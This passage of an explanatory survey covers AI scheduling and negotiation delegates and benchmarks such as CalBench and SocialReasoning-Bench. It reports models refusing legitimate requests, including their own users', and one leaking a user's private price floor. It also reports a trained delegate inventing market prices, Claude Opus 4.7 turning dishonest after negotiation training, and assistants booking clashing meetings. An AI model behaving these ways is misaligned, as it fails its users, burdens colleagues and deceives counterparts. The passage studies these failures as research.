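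In November, Microsoft (2026) gave early-access users a feature that searches their messages and meetings for tasks to hand to Cowork, such as replying to someone who is waiting for an answer. This shows users that others are waiting, but Cowork starts only when the user picks a suggestion, so it does nothing for those people while the user is away.

Both companies are also working on agents that need less direction. In October, Microsoft (2026) announced Autopilot, an always-on agent with its own mailbox, and planned to release it to early-access customers in November. *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google has a comparable agent for businesses in private preview. For individuals, *Put Gemini to work for you* (Woodward, 2026) announced on 17 November that Google's Tasks in Gemini was now free in six countries. Google says that Tasks can draft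 replies and send emails on the user's instruction. Microsoft promises that people will keep control of Autopilot's "consequential actions". It will matter to colleagues whether moving their meetings counts as consequential.

### A confirmation that missed the mistake

Asking the user protects other people only if she can spot the mistake. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Sadly Unfulfilled Promise of the Outlook Calendar Agent* describes a reviewer's attempt in July 2026 to add an eight-week cycling plan to a calendar with the agent, which Microsoft had introduced in late April. The agent recognised that the first week had two rides, but put both at the same time on Friday. It normally asks the user to confirm each new item, but this time it asked only once for both. The reviewer told it not to double-book or triple-book, which didn't help, and eventually gave up.

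The agent had interrupted its user without checking the calendar for a clash, which software can do more easily than a person. Nobody else had to attend the rides, but if they had been meetings with two colleagues, both colleagues might have received invitations for the same hour, and one meeting would have had to move. This is one person's experience with a new product, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur, but it does show that a confirmation step can fail at a very simple task.

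### Rules rehearsed on simulated people

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an assistant for the harder job of arranging a series of seminar speakers by email. The organiser writes policies in plain language, such as how long to wait before sending a reminder. The assistant proposes a plan and an action, and the organiser can approve them or ask it to redo them. It then drafts and sends emails or waits for replies. If a reply falls outside the policies, the assistant asks the organiser what to do.

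Speakers are doing the organiser a favour, so a clumsy reminder can make one drop out. Some organisers follow up after two days and others after a week. When dates clash, some "give faculty priority and ask students to be more flexible". Written down as a policy, this gives less weight to students' time. Students might be able to dispute the policy if they could see it, but the organiser writes the policies without the speakers' involvement.

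Before contacting anyone, the organiser can rehearse with a language model that plays the speakers. She describes each one, perhaps as a professor who answers slowly or a student who won't commit, and the model writes replies to match. Ten people used the system with simulated speakers in a two-day laboratory study. They were reluctant to delegate at first but relied on the assistant more as they watched it work and corrected its policies. Two organisers then used it for real events and found it useful, though it needed more background information at the start and a closer connection to their email.

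Rehearsal lets an assistant make mistakes, such as sending a third reminder too soon, without wasting the time of the people who will eventually get its emails. The Electric Elves' early mistakes wasted real colleagues' time. Simulation can also reveal gaps in the policies, such as what to do when a speaker offers a date and then withdraws it. An organiser could count how many messages each person would receive and reduce the number before going live.

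But the simulated speakers can't show how real ones would react. A real speaker may keep three Fridays free while waiting for a decision, and may quietly decide to refuse the next invitation. A simulated speaker's patience comes from a description that the organiser wrote and a model interpreted. The ten participants' growing reliance on the assistant therefore shows that people can get comfortable with it, but very little about whether recipients would too. The two deployments involved real events, but two organisers are too few to settle that question.

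### Less time on email, the same time in meetings

The best evidence from ordinary offices comes from a slightly earlier generation of assistants. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. They randomly gave half the workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could then summarise conversations and draft emails but did not move meetings on its own. The experiment ran from September 2023 to October 2024, and most firms took part for about six months.

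Before the experiment, the workers spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot reduced this by 1.3 hours. Many workers seldom used it, so the researchers also estimated the effect on those who used it in at least half the weeks because they had been given access. These regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%. Time in meetings on Teams, Microsoft's video-meeting program, didn't change significantly for either group.

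The random assignment makes this strong evidence that Copilot caused the drop in recorded email time. Some of the drop may come from how the time was measured. The clock started when a worker opened an email, so time spent reading a summary somewhere else might not have counted.

Dillon and colleagues suggest that email changed first because people can change how they handle email on their own, but need others to agree to shorten a meeting. They also considered whether Copilot made meetings more productive but people then held more of them, cancelling out any time saved. In that case the kinds of meetings people attended should have changed, but time in recurring meetings stayed about the same. Attendance at large meetings rose slightly, mostly in the first month, probably because firms were holding Copilot training sessions.

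If the need for agreement was the obstacle, meetings should have changed more where several colleagues had Copilot. The researchers split the workers into two halves by the share of their closest colleagues who had it, and found no significant differences between the halves. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because even in the upper half an average of 37% of close colleagues had Copilot, and many workers had only one close colleague with it. A better test would be to give Copilot to whole teams chosen at random.

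Regular Copilot users finished documents with several contributors about 25% sooner, but documents they wrote alone took as long as before. The researchers suggest that Copilot helped the main editor keep up with colleagues' changes. The editor didn't need anyone's permission to do that, even though the document was shared.

For the same reason, Outlook's newer features may change the result for meetings. A user who tells Copilot to decline conflicting invitations can spend less time in meetings without having to agree on a new norm with her team. The organiser then has to find another time or go ahead without her.

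### What the people at the other end got

The Copilot experiment also measured how quickly workers answered email, its closest measure of how long other people waited. Before the experiment, workers took 16.4 hours on average to answer a message, counting only those they answered within a week. Regular Copilot users became about 28 minutes faster, but the reported margin of error runs from about an hour faster to seven minutes slower, so the difference could easily be chance. These users saved several hours a week, while the people writing to them probably got replies at most an hour sooner on average.

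There was little sign of extra messages either. Workers with Copilot replied to about as many conversations as before, and those conversations were roughly 1% shorter. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers didn't see the emails' contents, so they couldn't tell whether recipients had to read longer or vaguer emails.

Access to Copilot made workers very slightly less punctual. Before the experiment, they arrived at least five minutes late or left at least five minutes early at 31% of meetings, and access raised that share by half a percentage point. For a worker with about ten meetings a week, that is one more such meeting every twenty weeks. The figure combines late arrivals, which can keep colleagues waiting, with early departures, which usually don't. A worker who can read a summary afterwards loses less by missing the start, but her colleagues may still need her there.

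There is little evidence about recipients, though the question of who bears the burden of delay depends most on it. Neither the Copilot experiment nor *DoubleAgents* measured how often an assistant moved other people's meetings, how much notice those people got, or how much work the changes caused them. Microsoft's and Google's help pages explain the features but give no such figures. The scheduling experiments with Togedule measured attendees' mental load, but that tool adjusted a poll and did not act for an absent user.

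Microsoft could fill much of this gap with the kind of records it already used. It could switch on automatic rescheduling for a random half of the users who want it, then compare how often the two groups' coworkers had meetings moved, how many messages followed and how soon the meetings took place. Dillon and colleagues identified each worker's closest coworkers from their shared emails, meetings and documents, but used this information only to see which of those coworkers had Copilot.

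## CalBench: five assistants, five private calendars

In a real office, it is hard to tell how much an assistant disrupts other people's plans, because nobody can see every calendar or knows what each appointment is worth to its owner. A simulation can provide this information. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation from Stanford University in which five language-model assistants arrange meetings for five imaginary people.

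Each assistant manages a calendar with 16 slots. A slot can be free or hold an errand or a meeting. Some errands can't be moved, and the rest each have a numerical displacement cost. In half of the games every move has a cost of 1, and in the other half moving an errand has a cost of 1, 10 or 100. Each assistant sees only its own calendar and costs. Five meetings arrive one after another, each for three of the five people, so each person has three to attend. The software builds the calendars around a hidden solution, which guarantees that all five meetings can fit.

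For each meeting, the three assistants involved first exchange messages to find a slot. They can also write to the two assistants outside the meeting, for example to ask whether an earlier meeting could move. An outsider they contact may then rearrange its own calendar. Each of the three then commits independently by submitting one package of changes that clears a slot and puts the meeting in it. The software rejects a package that would double-book someone or move a fixed errand, and lets the assistant try again. Finally, it checks that all three chose the same slot. If they didn't, the meeting fails and the game moves on.

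### A round with a quiet assistant

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have to meet in one of two slots. This example uses costs of 1, 2 and 3 because Zou and colleagues reduce the costs to that scale when they compare models.

| | Slot 4 | Slot 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | free | errand, cost 3 |
| Ben | free | free |
| Chloe | errand, cost 1 | free |

The best choice is slot 4, where Chloe moves an errand at a cost of 1. But Chloe's assistant says only that she is busy in slot 4 and free in slot 9. Ana's assistant can move what she has in slot 9, so it replies that slot 9 works. All three book slot 9, and Ana moves an errand that matters a lot to her.

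CalBench counts this as a success because the three calendars agree. The excess cost is the cost of people's moves minus the cost under the best schedule, here 3 − 1 = 2. The best schedule comes from an optimiser that sees all five calendars and adds up everyone's costs, which amounts to setting β at 1.

To measure fairness, the software compares each person's burden with what it would have been under the best schedule. Ana's was 3 higher, Chloe's was 1 lower, and the other three people's were the same, so the average increase is 0.4. Each assistant's fairness cost is the distance between its user's change and that average: 2.6 for Ana's, 1.4 for Chloe's and 0.4 for each of the others. A model's score is its average fairness cost over many games, and a lower score is fairer.

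Either assistant could have prevented the bad result. Chloe's could have said that her errand was easy to move, or Ana's could have said that hers was hard to move. Chloe's assistant spared Chloe a small inconvenience by keeping quiet, but caused a large one for Ana. Ana's assistant harmed its own user by keeping quiet too.

This measure of fairness treats the best schedule as fair by definition. If Chloe's errands are always the least disruptive to move, the best schedule will move them every time, and the fairness cost will be zero even though only she has had to reschedule.

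The last measure is privacy leakage. After each round, the software prompts every assistant to rate, from −3 to 3, how its beliefs about each slot in the others' calendars have changed. The largest possible change towards the truth counts as one slot of leakage, and a change away from the truth counts as none. Since nobody can arrange a meeting without revealing something, the first five slots of leakage per person in each game don't count.

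### Seven models in mixed teams

In the main test, the five assistants in each game ran on five different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini were in every game, and the fifth model was Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen 3.6 Plus.

When every move cost the same, the models differed little, with an average excess of 0.18 to 0.44 per meeting. With varied costs, GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest excess (1.49) and the worst fairness cost (1.376). Llama had the lowest excess (0.24) and the best fairness cost (0.627). It also leaked the least, at 3.49 slots beyond the free allowance, against 4.60 for GPT-5.4 Mini. DeepSeek booked the largest share of its meetings, 84.4%.

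If privacy always made schedules worse, Llama could not have done best on both. But its result is less impressive than it looks, because it booked fewer meetings than most of the others and the excess seems to cover only the meetings that a model managed to book. Zou and colleagues also report how the models did in games where they booked all three of their meetings, and how they did in earlier games where all five assistants ran on the same model:

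| Model | Games with all its meetings booked (of 90) | Share of those with any excess | Average excess per meeting in those | Excess per game in same-model teams, varied costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 11.5% | 0.76 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 62 | 19.4% | 0.27 | 122 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52 | 26.9% | 0.31 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 28.0% | 0.85 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 38 | 42.1% | 6.00 | 1,159 |
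| Llama 4 Maverick | 43 | 41.9% | 1.62 | 624 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 61 | 23.0% | 0.27 | 45 |

By these figures Llama is the second-worst model after GPT-5.4 Mini. The averages in the fourth column evidently use the original costs of 1, 10 and 100, since the smaller scale could hardly produce a 6. On the original scale, moving an errand that costs 100 when one that costs 1 would do adds 99 units. On the smaller scale it adds 2. Two such mistakes in Llama's 43 complete games would account for nearly all of its 1.62. The smaller scale therefore favours a model that makes a few very bad moves, and the person whose most important appointment has moved would probably prefer the original scale. (The same-model games used even larger costs, up to 1,000 for one errand, so the last column is not comparable with the others.)

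The leakage figures are also uncertain. Only 53% of the belief changes the assistants reported were in the right direction, so some of the "leakage" was probably lucky guessing. When Zou and colleagues had a separate model judge the same messages, it found about two and a half times as much leakage. A difference of one slot between two models is small compared with the gap between those two measurements.

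Same-model teams booked at least 91.7% of their varied-cost meetings, a higher share than even DeepSeek booked in mixed teams. Assistants from different companies may find it harder to agree on a slot, though the two sets of games also differed in other ways. That would matter because colleagues at different firms will often have different assistants.

### What GPT-5.4 Mini left out

Zou and colleagues searched the messages to find out why GPT-5.4 Mini did so badly. It proposed slots about as often as the other models and reported its availability at least as often, but it mentioned its own costs or constraints at a rate of 6.3%, compared with 29.2% for the others. They conclude that it protected privacy partly by withholding information its teammates needed in order to share the burden fairly. The search found only an estimated 63% of such mentions, but that is unlikely to explain such a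 large gap.

A model's excess counts only what its own user had to move, so GPT-5.4 Mini's silence seems to have hurt mainly its own user. It behaved more like Ana's assistant than Chloe's. Without being told that a slot was hard for its user to clear, its teammates had no reason to look for another. It may also have conceded too easily, a tendency that Microsoft Research's SocialReasoning-Bench tests directly.

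The earlier same-model games suggest that silence was only part of the problem. GPT-5.4 Mini moved high-cost errands 102 times in those games, more than any other model, after vague replies such as "I can make it work". Claude Sonnet 4.6 was similarly vague but made only 37 such moves, because it tracked the costs in its private reasoning. An assistant can therefore protect its own user without announcing a cost if it refuses bad slots, but this doesn't protect the other users, whose assistants need to be told when its errand is the low-cost one.

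Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, sent 712 of the 797 messages that stated a cost as a number in those games, and it had the lowest excess with varied costs. This fits the idea that not stating costs raises the excess, though Gemini may also just be better at planning. A fairer test would have one model play the same games twice, once with permission to state its costs and once without.

The instructions in the paper forbid assistants to share their cost functions and tell them to describe difficulty only in words. GPT-5.4 Mini may have followed this rule too strictly. The rule need not do much harm, since an errand has only three possible costs, which assistants could describe as "easy", "awkward" and "very hard". But the assistants would have to use these words in the same way, and the instructions don't assign a word to each cost.

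A delegate also reveals more by speaking first. In the mixed games, first speakers leaked 4.71 slots per meeting and the others leaked 3.78, but their excess costs were almost identical. The person whose assistant speaks first therefore gives up some privacy and gets a slot about as good as the others get.

The assistants mostly kept the reasons for appointments private. Zou and colleagues gave calendar entries labels such as a visit to an eating-disorder clinic, and found no leaks of these in the mixed games. In the earlier games, which included an assistant that asked prying questions, they found such details in 35 of 36,858 messages. They searched for 27 keywords, so they may have missed some. Assistants much more often passed on what they had learned about somebody else's availability, doing so in 6,971 messages. Chloe may not mind Ana's assistant knowing that she is free on Friday afternoon,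 but she may not want everybody to know.

Price could also lead users to choose a worse delegate. The paper estimates that GPT-5.4 Mini cost about 13 cents a game and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 71 cents. A user who picks the cheaper assistant saves about 58 cents, but if it writes a meeting into the wrong slot, all three attendees lose the meeting.

### Scripts that share their costs

Zou and colleagues also ran four protocols that use fixed messages and no language model. In the simplest, IMAP, one participant asks the other two what each slot would cost them, adds up the answers and picks the cheapest slot. SD-MAP proposes one slot at a time and allows only yes or no as an answer. The two versions of DSM ask people to score a list of slots from 0 to 11, and use a points system that is meant to keep the scores honest. With varied costs, the results were:

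| Protocol | What people reveal | Meetings booked | Excess | Fairness cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP | The cost of every slot | 100% | 0.32 | 0.665 |
| DSM-welfare | Scores for up to 12 slots at a time | 99.1% | 0.46 | 0.816 |
| SD-MAP | Yes or no to one slot at a time | 63.1% | 3.64 | 1.376 |
| DSM-private | Scores for one or two slots at a time | 48.9% | 2.08 | 1.865 |

Privacy clearly makes scheduling worse here. The two protocols that reveal little leave many meetings unbooked, and when they book one, somebody often moves the wrong thing. SD-MAP shares availability but hides costs, much as GPT-5.4 Mini did, and happens to have the same fairness cost. More disclosure doesn't always help, though. By the paper's measure for fixed messages, DSM-welfare leaked about twice as much as IMAP and still had a slightly higher excess.

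In the mixed teams, IMAP booked a larger share of its meetings than any of the language models did, and it needed only two messages per meeting. The comparison is somewhat unfair because IMAP was allowed to send the numbers that the language models had to keep private. Still, it suggests a sensible division of labour, in which a language model talks to people and a script exchanges those numbers with other delegates. People would have to accept that a colleague's software would have information about which of their hours they value most, though not their reasons.

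### When one meeting pushes out another

Errands affect only one person, but moving a meeting affects everyone who was going to attend. Modi and Veloso (2005) call this bumping in *Bumping Strategies for the Multiagent Agreement Problem*. When a new meeting takes an old one's slot, the old one has to move, and its new slot may already hold a third meeting.

They worked out how far this can spread under a simple rule that lets a meeting bump only meetings with fewer participants. Suppose four people want to meet, but three of them each have a different three-person meeting in the slot they choose. All three meetings move, and each may then push out two meetings of two people. The chain stops there because no meeting is smaller. In that case, the new meeting moves 3 + 6 = 9 others. If nobody appears twice, twelve people who weren't invited to it have to change their plans, six from the three-person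 meetings and six from the pairs.

Modi and Veloso compared four rules in a simulated organisation of 32 people at four ranks, where the highest-ranked had 90% of their slots full and the lowest-ranked had 30%. They tested each rule in 500 attempts to schedule a new four-person meeting and rebook any meetings it displaced. Always bumping existing meetings failed in about three-quarters of the attempts, because the agents were still moving meetings when time ran out. Never bumping failed in about half, and bumping only smaller meetings failed in 28%.

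The best rule failed in only 2%. It bumps a meeting if the people in it have emptier calendars than the people in the new one, since their meeting will be easier to place again. For example, if two people's calendars are 90% and 40% full, a random slot has a 6% chance of being free for both. If both are 30% full, the chance is 49%, so theirs is the meeting that should move. (The printed formula for "difficulty" is this chance of a free slot, so the rule works only if a lower value means a more difficult meeting.)

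The rule gets far more meetings booked, but in this organisation junior people have emptier calendars, so they do most of the rescheduling for their seniors' convenience. Someone with many free slots may still have important meetings. The rule also gives people a reason to block out hours they don't need, because those with fuller calendars have to move fewer meetings. The subordinates in Jonathan Grudin's account of early scheduling software left their calendars empty, which would put them at a disadvantage under this rule.

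CalBench's SD-MAP comes from this work, but its results provide no evidence about the best rule. Because Zou and colleagues treated everyone as equally hard to schedule, a meeting can bump only one with fewer people. Every CalBench meeting has three people, so SD-MAP never bumped a meeting.

The language models could move earlier meetings, but sometimes handled this badly. In the same-model games, the software recorded 74 cases in which assistants left a meeting in different slots on different people's calendars. In one game, an assistant running on Qwen moved an earlier meeting, and the next three rounds failed. With only five people, a moved meeting can involve at most two people who aren't in the new one, so CalBench can't show a chain of moved meetings spreading through a large office.

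### Costs without minutes

CalBench counts moves and failed meetings but does not penalize assistants for taking longer to agree. A pair that settles a meeting in one exchange gets the same excess as a pair that needs a dozen, if both choose the same slot. The paper does count messages, but nobody in the simulation has to hold several slots free while the assistants negotiate, as Calendar.help's invitees did.

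The assistants also have nobody to ask. They start with an exact displacement cost for every errand, which removes the quality gap that makes a real delegate defer to its user. A real assistant that saw "dentist" in Ana's calendar would have to guess whether it was a check-up or an extraction. *Ask Less, Ask Better* covers only the user's side of that problem. In its tests, a budget of one question reduced the burden of questions by 73%, or by 38% when the count included requests exempt from the budget.

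Zou and colleagues assume that the assistants report truthfully, and leave lying for later work. The public leaderboard may reward lying. It rates models on meetings booked, cost and privacy, but not fairness, and each assistant's cost rating depends on its own user's costs. In the example, Chloe's assistant would improve its cost rating relative to Ana's by hiding the low-cost errand. A developer who trained a delegate to rank high on that leaderboard could produce one that pushes costs onto its user's colleagues.

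The ranking of the seven models is probably out of date, because stronger models have appeared since June 2026. Those models may plan better and ask better questions, but they still can't know what an errand is worth to Chloe unless her assistant tells them. Two newer tests also give each agent a private calendar. In *MASBench* (2026), every agent hears every message, so no agent can tell another something privately or miss an answer. *From Belief Inference to Task Action* (2026) adapts CalBench's tasks and keeps the private messages. Each of the five agents must propose a schedule for all five meetings, which shows whether it has understood calendars it has never seen.

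A designer could test deferring by hiding some of the displacement costs in CalBench until a simulated user replies, and penalizing the other two people for every turn they wait. Chloe's assistant would then have to decide whether finding out that her errand is easy to move is worth keeping Ana and Ben waiting.

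## SocialReasoning-Bench: delegates that give way too easily

In CalBench, GPT-5.4 Mini didn't say how inconvenient changes would be for its user and often moved appointments that mattered to her. A delegate like that books the meeting quickly because it doesn't stop to ask its user or argue with the other side, but it accepts a worse time for her. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (May 2026) measures how much of a user's interest delegates give up in this way.

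In SocialReasoning-Bench's calendar task, an assistant manages one person's calendar for a single day, and another person's agent asks for a meeting. The assistant starts with a score between 0 and 1 for each slot, showing how much its user would like to meet then. The requester's preferences are the inverse of the user's, so the best slot for one is the worst for the other. At least three slots are free in both calendars, and the user values each of them differently. The requester always opens by proposing a time when the user is busy, and the two agents have at most ten rounds to agree on a time. In a second task, the assistant buys a product for its user and haggles with a seller over the price.

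### Scoring a meeting time

Suppose Ana and a requester, Dan, are both free at nine, one and four o'clock, and Ana values these times at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that her assistant secures for her. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, use an adapted version of the task and give the formula as

outcome optimality = (v(chosen) − v(worst)) / (v(best) − v(worst))

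Here v is Ana's value for a slot, and "best" and "worst" are her highest and lowest values among the slots that both people have free. Nine o'clock scores 1, four o'clock scores 0, and one o'clock scores (0.6 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 0.57.

A high score can be luck, since Dan might happen to propose a time that suits Ana. The benchmark therefore also measures due diligence, the share of the assistant's decisions that match those of a scripted competent advocate. The advocate gathers information before acting, first proposes a time its user likes, and concedes only when better options have run out. Suppose Ana's assistant checks her calendar, turns down the clash, offers one o'clock, and books it when Dan agrees. If the advocate would have done the same except for offering nine o'clock first, three of the four decisions match and the score is 0.75.

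Microsoft Research calls a result "robust" if the outcome and diligence scores are both at least 0.5. A good outcome without diligence is "lucky", a poor outcome despite diligence is "ineffective", and a result that fails on both is "negligent". Ana's assistant's result counts as "robust", though it never asked for her favourite time.

### Nearly every meeting booked, often at a poor time

Microsoft Research tested four models against an opponent that always ran on Gemini 3 Flash. All four booked nearly every meeting and closed nearly every sale. But their calendar outcomes were below the midpoint on average, and their marketplace outcomes were at or near zero, meaning the seller got almost everything there was to bargain over. Microsoft Research also tested each model with extra instructions to consult every available source and push for the best outcome for its user.

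| Model | Gain in outcome from the instructions | Robust calendar tasks | Most common marketplace result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Almost none | 63% | Negligent (95%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 in calendar tasks, 0.12 in the marketplace | Over 50% | Ineffective (about 90%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Between the two above | Over 50% | Ineffective (about 90%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Between the first two | 90% | Ineffective (about 90%) |

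If the three free slots score 0, 0.5 and 1, GPT-5.4's gain of 0.21 is equivalent to moving the meeting to the next-better slot in about four tasks out of ten. That is a useful improvement from adding a few lines of text, but many users still got a worse time than they could have had.

The low calendar averages are hard to reconcile with Gemini's 90%. If 90% of its tasks scored at least 0.5, its average can't be lower than 0.45. For the average to be below 0.5, those tasks must have averaged less than 0.56, which would mean nearly all those meetings landed close to the midpoint. A simpler explanation is that the two figures come from different conditions. Microsoft Research doesn't state which instructions the models had for either figure, or whether "on average" refers to each model or to all four together.

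The software's documentation leaves this unresolved. Microsoft's *Generating data* gives a default minimum of two shared free slots, while the announcement gives three. If there are only two slots, one scores 1 and the other 0, so 90% robust would mean an average score of at least 0.9.

Results also depend heavily on the set-up. In the versions that Hua and colleagues adapted, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.673 in the calendar task and 0.804 in the marketplace, where it had previously scored close to zero. The paper doesn't explain the difference, although several researchers worked on both projects. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, scored 0.702 and 0.985 on the same tasks. Giving way on price may therefore depend on the model and the test conditions, and newer models may be able to overcome it.

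In an earlier simulated marketplace, Microsoft Research had found that agents accepted the first offer in up to 93% of cases, the highest rate it saw. Accepting at once is convenient for the other side, but in the calendar task the first proposal always clashes with something. In one published example, GPT-4.1 accepted it without checking whether its user was free. The requester got an immediate answer, but the user was left with two meetings at the same time. The people in the meeting she had booked first might then have had to move it or wait for her.

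### Giving in and refusing too much

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested 13 models in conversations where another party pressed them for secrets or concessions. In its example, a woman selling her car tells her agent that she won't take less than $12,000 and that it must keep this figure private. The agent reveals the figure as soon as the buyer asks, then accepts a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $11,500.

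Nine of the models failed their users in fewer than 20% of cases. Three others, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 54% to 75%, mostly because they refused legitimate requests, including some from their own users. A prompt with seven loyalty rules did not help these three. They already refused too much, and the prompt instructed them to treat the other party as an adversarial stranger.

Across the prompts and training methods that Li and Shi tried, fewer leaks generally came with more refusals. They think this trade-off is structural, but one of their results suggests that part of it is easy to remove. Under the seven rules, an agent refused its user's own requests in 9 of 12 tests because it mistook her for the adversary. When they added a short tag to each message showing who the agent was talking to, these refusals fell to 3 of 12, and leaks did not become more likely. The other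 parties in these tests were all language models, and people might wear an agent down more easily than the models did.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tried both extremes with simple scripts that negotiated refunds, bills and sales, and checked them against duties that the law places on human agents. A script that took the first offer accepted terms beyond its user's limit in 99% of scenarios. When a script never conceded, the other side walked away in 97% of scenarios. A careful script, which shared useful evidence and asked its user before accepting a borderline offer, succeeded in 92%. The 17 language models Liu tested had success rates from 6% to 75%.

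Asking worked so well partly because the simulated user always replied at once, so a question used only one of the script's ten turns. If the user had been on a plane, the other side would have had to wait, and the offer might have lapsed.

### Training a delegate to hold out

Hua and colleagues trained a small language model, with four billion parameters, to bargain harder. Their method, SocialRL, lets the model play out whole negotiations and rewards it at the end according to the outcome for its user. Training raised its average calendar score from 0.301 to 0.540. To see how its behaviour had changed, the researchers compared it with a version trained only on the marketplace task, as a stand-in for the model before calendar training:

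| Calendar tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting booked | 92% | 74% |
| User's best slot | 16% | 38% |
| Score of zero | 63% | 35% |

A request that ends without a meeting also scores zero. After training, the share of requests that ended this way rose from 8% to 26%, while the share that ended in the user's worst slot fell from 55% to 9%. Users did better on average, but 18 more requesters in every 100 got no meeting.

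The reward explains at least part of this. Since no meeting and the worst slot both score zero, the delegate loses nothing by refusing the worst slot until the rounds run out. That slot is the requester's favourite, so the requester loses most when the talks fail. The user may lose too, because if Ana would rather meet Dan at four o'clock than not at all, this reward trains her delegate to refuse a meeting she wants. Giving some credit for any meeting she would accept would correct the problem and spare some requesters a wasted negotiation.

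Harder bargaining also made the model less honest. In a task about second-hand goods, it had no information on what similar items cost, but it learned to support its offers with market comparisons, some of them invented. Li and Shi point to a similar problem in a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic found that training it in business skills and resistance to adversarial agents had contributed to dishonest behaviour. Opus 4.8, which didn't have that training, was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. These two examples give developers a reason to test for lying whenever they reward toughness, though they don't prove that a tough delegate has to lie.

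### What the score leaves out

According to Microsoft's *Running benchmarks*, the software scores the assistant on whether it completed the task, protected private information, got a good outcome for its user and checked its facts before acting. It doesn't measure what the requester lost or how many rounds the bargaining took. An assistant that gets Ana nine o'clock in the tenth round receives the same outcome score as one that gets it in the second.

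Suppose Dan's value for each slot is one minus Ana's, which makes his values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8. Moving the meeting from one o'clock to nine then gives Ana 0.3 and takes 0.3 from Dan. Suppose also that each extra round costs Dan 0.02, because he has to keep all three slots free in the meantime. If β is the weight on his losses, three more rounds of bargaining to get nine o'clock are worth

0.3 − β · (0.3 + 3 × 0.02) = 0.3 − 0.36β

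This is positive only if β is below about 0.83. At β = 1, all three slots are equally good for the pair, so the assistant should settle on any of them as soon as it can. Outcome optimality sets β at 0. The diligence score also favors holding out, because the model advocate tries all its better options before it concedes. Two programs can get through ten rounds in minutes, but if Dan answers the messages himself, each round might take an hour.

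The case for speaking up is stronger because real preferences are seldom exact opposites. Dan may hardly care whether they meet at nine or at one. With a single counter-proposal, Ana would then gain 0.3 and Dan would lose 0.02, and an assistant that accepts one o'clock without asking misses that gain. *SocialReasoning-Bench* can't show whether a delegate finds times that suit both people, because it contains no such times. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) comes closer with HICO-Bench, which checks whether a plan fits both participants' private conditions and whether what they said supports it.

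Microsoft Research concedes that its scores give an assistant the same credit for beating any requester. The software generates seven requests for each imaginary employee, including one each from a boss, a client, a direct report and a stranger. The researchers want future scores to take account of power and rapport, and warn that pushing a senior executive too hard could damage a valuable relationship.

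That would protect the executive because the user needs the executive's goodwill. The user depends less on a junior employee's goodwill, so a delegate trained on such a score might give way to the executive and hold firm with the junior employee. Calendar.help's organisers made a similar distinction when they avoided using the assistant with people senior to them. To protect the junior employee, the score would have to count their loss directly.

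### Being able to refuse

A good reply to these objections is that nobody can trust a delegate to decide when to yield if it can't hold a position. If Dan has to collect a child from school at one o'clock and Ana merely dislikes early meetings, letting him have his preferred time is considerate. But an assistant that yields to everyone would do the same for a salesman with no reason, so its concession to Dan would reflect no judgement about his needs.

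Microsoft Research's tests with manipulative requesters support this reply. In the calendar task, the three models other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused to deal with these requesters, and then got substantially worse times for their users. A delegate that gives way under pressure therefore benefits whoever pushes hardest, who may not be the person with the most to lose, and does nothing for a colleague who politely accepts whatever time is left.

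The reply justifies testing whether a delegate can refuse, but not treating the highest score as the best behaviour. *SocialReasoning-Bench* never rewards giving up a better time for the other person's sake, so a delegate with good judgement and one that never yields willingly could get the same score. Running each negotiation twice would distinguish them. In one version the requester would have a pressing reason for the time he wants, such as a child to collect from school, and in the other only a mild preference. The user would state beforehand how much weight to give other people's needs. A good delegate would yield to the pressing reason and bargain over the mild preference. Some of the pressing reasons should be false, since a requester's delegate that can invent market prices can also invent those.

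## Delegates of people who do not share a goal

Ana and Dan want to meet this week, and each has a delegate that does exactly what its user wants and gives no weight to anyone else. Both can end up worse off than they would with delegates that gave some weight to the other person, even though the arrangement looks fair because each of them is represented.

Suppose each delegate can either send a list of free times at once or wait for the other's list. If both send lists, they find a good time today, which is worth 6 to each user. If only Dan's delegate sends one, Ana's delegate picks the time Ana likes best, and she gets 8. Dan gets 1, because he has to keep several slots free and then ends up with a poor one. If both delegates wait, Ana and Dan have to notice the problem themselves and arrange a time by phone on Friday, which is worth 2 to each of them.

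| | Dan's delegate sends a list | Dan's delegate waits |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's delegate sends a list | Ana 6, Dan 6 | Ana 1, Dan 8 |
| Ana's delegate waits | Ana 8, Dan 1 | Ana 2, Dan 2 |

Ana's delegate gets more for her by waiting, whether Dan's delegate waits (2 instead of 1) or not (8 instead of 6). The same is true for Dan's, so both wait, and their users get 2 each instead of the 6 each they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Making the delegates more obedient would not help, because both already obey perfectly.

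### Control and cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses situations of this kind. In a delegation game, each principal has one agent, and only the agents act. A control failure occurs when an agent does not act as its principal would want. A cooperation failure occurs when the agents work badly together, even if each acts as its own principal would want. Ana and Dan suffer only a cooperation failure.

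Either kind of failure can come from what the agents want or from how well they pursue it, so there are four measures:

| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Control | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How near an agent comes to its best response to the others |
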